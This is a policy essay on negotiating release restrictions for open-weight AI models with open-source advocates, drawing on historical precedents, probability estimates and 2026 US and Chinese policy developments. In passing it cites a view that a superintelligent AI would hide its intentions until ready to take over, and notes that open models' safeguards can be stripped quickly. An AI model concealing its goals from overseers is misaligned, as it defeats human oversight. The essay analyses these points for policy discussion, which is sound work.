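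Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent. He argued that nobody had shown that open research had harmed national security, and that restraint would drive good people out of a field that banks and ordinary citizens needed to protect their data. He thought the NSA could do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. He did not think making the review voluntary solved the problem, because researchers who had just seen a secrecy order might not feel free to refuse.

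Many cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA, which asked for changes to only a few, and open research still grew quickly. The limits of a voluntary system became obvious in 1989, when Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast software encryption. According to the activist John Gilmore, the NSA had pressed the company not to publish. One of the paper's reviewers gave Gilmore a copy, and he posted it on the internet.

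The researchers who accepted review may have done so because they feared a law giving the government control over cryptography papers, a possibility the agency's director had raised. Their alternative to a deal was therefore weak, and Tenbrunsel and colleagues' experiment suggests that people stand on principle less when their alternative is weak. The episode shows that a research community committed to publication can tolerate a review it is free to ignore, but not that the community thought the review was right.

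### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program have to decide when to tell the public. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before the software company repairs it. If they wait, the company may take years to repair it or never do so. In the 1990s many researchers came to favour full disclosure, partly because private reports had so often failed to bring about repairs. Software companies preferred that researchers wait for a repair, and called this "responsible disclosure".

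The term "responsible disclosure" implied that researchers who disclosed flaws in other ways were irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, published a flaw in Windows five days after reporting it to Microsoft, because he had failed to get the company to commit to a fix within 60 days. The following month, Google's security team defended deadlines and criticised the word "responsible". Two days later, Microsoft announced that it would use the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead, because the old one had distracted people from the problem.

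The new name resembles a symbolic concession, since Microsoft gave up a moral claim but changed little in practice. It still asked researchers to wait for a fix and did not accept a fixed deadline. Nobody seems to have measured whether the change made researchers more cooperative, and the arguments continued. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw when its 90-day deadline ran out, two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix. Microsoft complained publicly. Google kept the deadline but soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies about to release a fix. By Google's own count in 2019, companies had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws it reported to them.

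In 2009 three well-known security researchers declared that there would be "no more free bugs", because companies were profiting from their unpaid work. Many companies now pay rewards for reports of software flaws, usually on condition that the finder keeps quiet until the flaw is fixed. This is the nearest precedent for paying a developer to delay releasing weights. Many researchers accept it, but some object to programmes that forbid them to publish at all. They seem willing to be paid to delay publication, but not to give up the right to publish.

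With software, the delay can end once the flaw is repaired. Dangerous weights have no such repair, so delaying their release makes sense only if people use the time, for example to test the model or strengthen defences against it.

### The pause in bird flu research

H5N1 influenza rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Both wanted to publish so that health officials could watch for the same mutations in nature. In December a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

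On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They said they were confident of the work's safety and value, but that governments and the public needed time to discuss it. They had not agreed to censor the papers. The next month, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

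In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had made clear that Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials had also found no workable way to send the details only to people who needed them. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence, which he applied for under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

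The researchers announced a 60-day pause on new experiments but did not end it until January 2013, after a year. Those with American funding then kept waiting for new government rules. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding a wider range of such experiments, and it did not resume until December 2017. An open-weights advocate could read this history as proof that researchers can pause and still publish, or as a warning that short pauses can become long ones.

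### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the limit temporary? | Did peers administer it? | Did it end in publication? | Was money offered? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunc-Tank | No limit on publication | Senior developers ran the fund | Debian published etch late | Yes, $6,000 each | Two accepted and others protested |
| Use-limited licences | No | No, each licensor set the terms | The code was already public | No | Debian and the Open Source Initiative refused |
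| Cryptography review | Yes, for most papers | No, but scientists nominated most of the appeals committee | Usually | No | Many took part, Davida dissented |
| Disclosure of flaws | Yes, where researchers set a deadline | Partly, since researchers set deadlines and companies made repairs | Usually | Sometimes | Widely accepted, with disputes over timing |
| H5N1 pause | Yes, though 60 days became a year | Yes, but governments influenced its end | Yes, both papers in full | No | The leading laboratories accepted |

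Researchers accepted limits that were mostly temporary and usually ended in publication, but refused licences that would have restricted users permanently. Whether peers administered the limits seems to have mattered less, because many cryptographers sent papers to an intelligence agency. Whether money was involved does not distinguish the limits they accepted from those they refused.

These cases cannot prove that people accept a limit because it is temporary. The table has only four limits, but four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways. The features also tend to occur together, since a limit with an end date is more likely to end in publication. The licences controlled what users did with published work, while the other three limits delayed publication. The people who refused the licences were also not the people who accepted the delays.

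The choice of cases is also a problem, because well-documented disputes tend to be those that ended publicly. A cryptographer who quietly dropped a paper after a call from the NSA would have left little trace. Other examples would have given a less hopeful picture. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. He was a peer, offered no money, and had a strong argument about safety, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. They might have refused because Szilard had no end date to offer and could not promise that rival laboratories would also wait, but Joliot's belief in open science or his wish to be first might also explain the refusal.

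Nobody asked the researchers in these cases whether they held publication as a protected value. Those who agreed to wait may have had only a strong preference for openness. If so, we can learn little about absolutists from their agreement. Davida came closest to refusing on principle, but he based his dissent largely on predictions about harm and usefulness.

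## Whether release restrictions can be negotiated

The leading flu laboratories paused their experiments for a year without a law forcing them to. A pessimist would say that open weights are different, because some advocates will never agree to wait and it takes only one of them to ruin the effort. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some advocates hold openness as a protected value.
2. Any release restriction would require them to give it up.
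3. They reject every kind of compensation for giving it up.
4. One refusal is enough to defeat a restriction, because nobody can recall published weights.
5. Therefore no negotiated restriction can work.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a person who refuses to comply can defeat a restriction only if she has a dangerous model to publish. For example, a volunteer who maintains a text editor has no weights to release, even if she refuses every offer on principle.

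At least a few advocates plausibly hold openness as a protected value, since the Free Software Foundation firmly opposes use-limited licences, but nobody knows how many do. The other premises are more doubtful.

### Restrictions an advocate could accept

Some strong defenders of openness accept conditions on release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if only a few companies control the best models, and argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default. But it says this does not mean "an absolutist commitment to open-sourcing everything". It argues that governments should, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with public testing institutes, and document why they decided to publish.

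The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, written in July 2026 as Washington considered restrictions, calls it sensible to seek "a more mindful approach" to developing and releasing models, but then argues against restrictions. The industry letter that Nvidia published the same week admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". People who make such concessions are probably not absolutists, so their positions don't show what an absolutist would accept. But even Stallman's rule, which sounds absolute, permits a voluntary delay.

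The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, is more pessimistic. The first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act concluded that the bill would not kill open source, but called it awful because the regulator could change the bill's thresholds. He complains that some opponents object even to bills that in practice put no restrictions on open models. He thinks no law can deal with catastrophic risks while also letting people publish any model they like, whatever the government decides.

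He is right that these two aims conflict, and the proposal in AI Frontiers doesn't resolve it. The proposal would require developers to test a model and explain their release decision, but they could apparently still publish a model that did badly. Advocates and officials could therefore agree on testing and still disagree about who decides whether to release a model that fails.

The worry about thresholds is more reasonable than he allows. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. The order came in an unpublished letter that required export licences for every foreign user, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. The episode gives advocates grounds to fear how officials would use a flexible power over open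 weights.

Congress could limit that power by writing the thresholds into the statute so that a regulator can't lower them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it, and the burden of proof was on the censor. Under similar rules for weights, an agency might get sixty days to test a model, after which the developer could publish it unless the agency persuaded a judge to block the release.

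Testers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and examine what it can do without them. This addresses another objection, that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* discusses this objection while arguing for government review.

The premise about compensation is also too broad. It fits the material offers in the field surveys but not the symbolic concessions, which calmed absolutists without necessarily winning their agreement. An advocate who would never take a contract to withhold a model might accept a law that briefly delayed release but guaranteed everyone's right to publish afterwards, because she would be giving up a little openness to protect the rest.

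### One refusal among ten

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. They assumed all the members want what is best for everyone. If each acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group.

Suppose ten laboratories have equally capable models, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges this honestly, but has a 10% chance of getting it wrong and publishing. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. If they voted and followed the majority, a model would be published only if at least six made the same mistake, a chance of about one in 7,000. The real difference would be smaller, because laboratories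 that read the same research tend to make the same mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage members of a group from acting alone. This could persuade a developer who publishes because she thinks the danger is small, since disagreement from nine colleagues is a reason to doubt her estimate. It would not persuade a developer who thinks withholding is wrong, because she can accept her colleagues' estimate of the danger and still believe she has a duty to publish.

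If the ten laboratories agree to withhold their models and each is 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table shows how this chance varies with the number of developers and how likely each is to comply.

| Chance that each developer complies | All of 3 comply | All of 10 comply | All of 20 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
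| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

These figures assume that the developers decide independently. If the same law or fear of lawsuits led them all to comply, they would tend to keep or break the agreement together. With ten developers, each 95% likely to comply, the chance that all ten comply could then be anywhere between 60% and 95%.

The damage from one refusal also depends on the restriction's purpose. If the developers want to keep a capability out of public hands permanently, a single release ends the effort. If they agree to wait six months so that hospitals and banks can prepare, and one publishes after four, the hospitals and banks have still had four months. One refusal does even less damage to a sixty-day test, because if one of ten developers refuses, testers can still examine the other nine models.

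### Who has a dangerous model to publish

The strongest open-weight models come from companies. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models in mid-July 2026, behind only systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led the models whose weights were already public, ahead of models from DeepSeek and MiniMax. Alibaba had just previewed another large model and promised to publish its weights.

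Just Security lists Mistral, Nvidia, Thinking Machines, the Allen Institute for AI, Google and Reflection AI as alternatives to these Chinese developers. Only the Allen Institute is a non-profit, and none of its models was among the leaders in July. So no organisation that is clearly a principled advocate currently seems able to train a near-frontier model. Some founders and engineers at these companies may hold openness as a protected value, but the companies have to satisfy investors, customers and governments. Meta once promoted open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny". By August 2025 it was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, according to AI Frontiers.

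An employee who thinks it wrong to withhold a dangerous model's weights could still copy and post them, much as John Gilmore posted the cryptography paper that Xerox had held back. Laboratories have to guard against this with security, since they can't negotiate with someone they haven't identified. Training may also become cheap enough for a university or a group of volunteers to build a model that only large companies can build today. An agreement among a few companies would then protect the public only until others caught up.

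For now, principled advocates matter mainly for other reasons. They modify models after release, which can include removing safeguards. They can keep copies available after a company takes down its own. They also influence what other programmers consider decent behaviour, which may affect where talented engineers choose to work.

Open-weights advocates have rich political allies. On 22 July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against denying American start-ups access to open models, according to Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Advocates can add a moral argument to that economic one. If they refuse to support a restriction, they may help defeat it in Congress. But that takes many people and a vote, while a developer with a dangerous model can act alone.

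### Who could sign for a movement

Officials who wanted to negotiate would struggle to find a counterpart, because nobody can promise that the movement will stop objecting in return for a government concession. The Free Software Foundation speaks only for itself. Debian can hold a vote, but the result binds only Debian. The companies that signed the July letter did not promise to comply with anything, and most people who publish or modify models don't belong to any organisation that could make that promise for them.

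Organisations can make narrower promises. The Open Source Initiative can say whether it would still call a model open if the developer delayed its release. Hugging Face can decide which models it will host, and a laboratory can sign a contract about its own weights.

The government could also consult widely and write the resulting terms into a law that applies to everyone. It would then need to reduce opposition, but it wouldn't need unanimous consent. Leaders who would lose their members' trust by endorsing a compromise wouldn't have to endorse it. They could criticise it in public and put their effort into fighting worse proposals.

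### Law over objection

A government could also impose a restriction without consulting the advocates. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, discusses what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

Whether a ban can be negotiated depends on whom it covers. The Atlantic Council lists difficulties with banning Chinese models after their release. An American company may already run one on its own servers, an American start-up may have improved one, and someone may host the improved version in Europe. Officials would have to track copies and decide how much a model must change before it no longer counts as Chinese.

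A restriction on release avoids most of this because it applies to developers before copies exist. Only a few developers can train the most capable models, and they need large computing centres that are hard to hide. In another Lawfare article, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

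But many of those developers are outside American jurisdiction. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available even if the United States restricts its own developers. American customers already use them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A restriction that applied only in the United States could weaken the developers who comply and fail to keep dangerous models from anyone.

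The Wilson Center also argues that people who want to make biological or nuclear weapons are held back mostly by a lack of practical skills, equipment and materials, and much less by a lack of written information. If so, controls on companies that sell synthetic DNA might prevent more deaths than a release restriction would, and advocates of openness would have little reason to oppose those controls.

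Congress would have to pass a law over the advocates' objections, and the advocates' allies lobby Congress. The government has mostly avoided such a fight. *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024) describes how a federal agency studied the risks of open weights and, in 2024, recommended monitoring them instead of restricting their release. Passing a law would probably mean negotiating with companies and legislators instead of with principled advocates. A law could still be worth the effort. If legal penalties raised each of the ten laboratories' chance of complying from 95% to 99%, the chance that all of them complied would rise from about 60% to about 90%.

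### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he advised people who worry about AI not to fight them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argued that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster and overreacts once a small one has happened, so activists should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

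He thinks crime is different because governments will ban open models if criminals use them to cause billions of dollars in damage, long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. The median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to cause a ban.

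Alexander calls pre-emptive action a "doomed battlefield" because supporters of open weights are strong and "totally convinced of the righteousness of their cause". He also thinks they have a point, because open weights are one of the few ways for people to own the AI they depend on. He would therefore give supporters a chance to show that they can manage the risks.

He raises one objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that a very large attack may become possible before a small one has served as a warning. He considers this a real risk but expects better tools to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

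A more serious problem is that a ban after the first attack would not recall the model the attackers used, or any other model already published. Chinese laboratories release capable new models every few months, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. If Congress took a year to respond, attackers could keep several generations of models better than the one used in the first attack.

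Alexander also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone else. He says the gap has been stable for years, but it has narrowed on cyber tasks. The Manhattan Institute notes that the British estimate for those tasks was six to ten months in 2025 and is now four to seven.

A small warning may not produce the reaction he expects. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that in October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. By early December, the United States had not banned open weights. Those attacks may have been too minor to test his prediction, but nobody knows how bad an attack would have to be to test it.

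Both sides could instead agree now on a restriction that starts only after a disaster. Suppose the head of the small laboratory puts the chance of a serious attack with an open-weight model in the next three years at 5%, while an official puts it at 50%. A restriction triggered by such an attack should seem a small concession to her, because she doubts it will ever apply, and valuable to him. It would also protect her from the much broader law that a frightened Congress might pass. They would have to name in advance who decides whether an open-weight model contributed to the attack, since nobody logs what people do with a downloaded copy. The restriction wouldn't recall published models either, but it could start within days of an attack instead of after a year of debate.

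### Dealing only with companies

Because companies train the most dangerous models, a government could make an agreement with them without involving the advocates. The Manhattan Institute has proposed such a deal, in which companies would get antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, independently evaluated open releases. Leading closed laboratories want the protection so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation.

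The laboratories would receive a legal benefit for publishing more, whereas the offers that might insult an absolutist are payments for publishing less. Advocates would get models that might otherwise have stayed closed, without being paid or asked to give anything up. Some could still think it wrong to reward a company for doing what it should have done anyway.

Advocates may also dislike the bargain that the schedule would make permanent. The Manhattan Institute wants published models to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, but admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. A laboratory would have a strong incentive to publish a model well behind its best. AI Frontiers objects to that arrangement, in which people can own older AI but must rent the best from a few companies.

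The proposal is a weak release restriction. Its evaluations cover only models that laboratories publish in exchange for the legal protection, so a company that didn't want the protection could publish a model without an evaluation. The proposal also gives a government no power over Moonshot or Z.ai.

Congress could strengthen such a contract by extending antitrust protection to agreements to withhold dangerous models. Otherwise, rival laboratories that agree to delay their products could face an antitrust suit, even if their only aim is safety. Small open developers should be able to join on the same terms, or the largest companies could use the agreement against them. The contract would cover the companies most able to do harm, but an employee could still leak the weights, and advocates who had no part in the contract could still campaign against it.

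### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed a restriction that could cover the world's strongest open-weight models. No talks between Western officials and open-weights advocates produced it. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited or restricted exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

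- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

Kimi K3 is large enough to meet the size test. Selling access to the same model through an app or website would need no licence. Stallman objects to server-only access, so for him the rule exempts the wrong kind of access.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would have to stop using a model they had downloaded. For new models, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source technology, with immediate clearance once a company files. An analyst quoted by Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Even with automatic licences, the ministry would learn about releases in advance,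 and officials could later end automatic approval. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, not that it intends to.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal. A temporary registration requirement has applied since October. It covers licensing model weights for use abroad, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The promised exemptions do not yet have legal force.

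Chinese companies had already become more cautious by mid-November. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. The proposal may not be the only reason. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the model in August, two months before the ministries acted. Alibaba may also expect to earn more from a closed model.

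These changes weaken both the claim that a restriction can work only if principled advocates consent and the objection that foreign models will always be available. Five of the leading open developers are Chinese companies, and their government can pressure all of them. But the United States can't rely on rules that Beijing may loosen whenever open models serve its interests. In July, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI.

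The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. If each required its own laboratories to test the most capable models before release, American developers could no longer argue that they alone had to wait. An advocate might accept equal treatment but still dislike two powerful states deciding together what everyone may download.

### Terms that advocates might accept

The following table is an inference from experiments on other values, advocates' published positions, and the limits that researchers accepted in the past. Nobody has offered these terms to a representative group of principled advocates.

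| Term | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers remove dangerous material from the training data | Most would accept | Users can still run, change and share the model |
| All capable models, open and closed, wait 60 days for a publicly funded test, and developers then decide | Many would accept | The delay ends on a known date and favours no rival |
| A restriction begins only after a serious attack involving an open-weight model | Some would accept | It costs little to people who think such an attack unlikely |
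| An agency can stop a model that fails its test, but only if it convinces a court | Divided | It limits officials' power but allows a permanent refusal |
| Only approved users may have the weights | Most would refuse | The public loses the freedom to run and share the model |
| A licence forbids certain uses | The Free Software Foundation and its allies would refuse | It breaks their firmest rule |
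| The government pays a developer to withhold a model | Absolutists would refuse, perhaps angrily | It puts a price on openness |
| An agency can prohibit releases for as long as it likes | Almost all would refuse | It combines a permanent loss with unlimited discretion |

Supporters of restriction would probably care most about the power to block the release of a model that fails its test. Without it, testers could find that a model helps untrained people make a dangerous pathogen, and the developer could still publish it after sixty days. An absolutist may reject that power however carefully Congress limits it. Other advocates might accept it for a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons, if the agency had to show the court that the model adds substantially to what people can already download.
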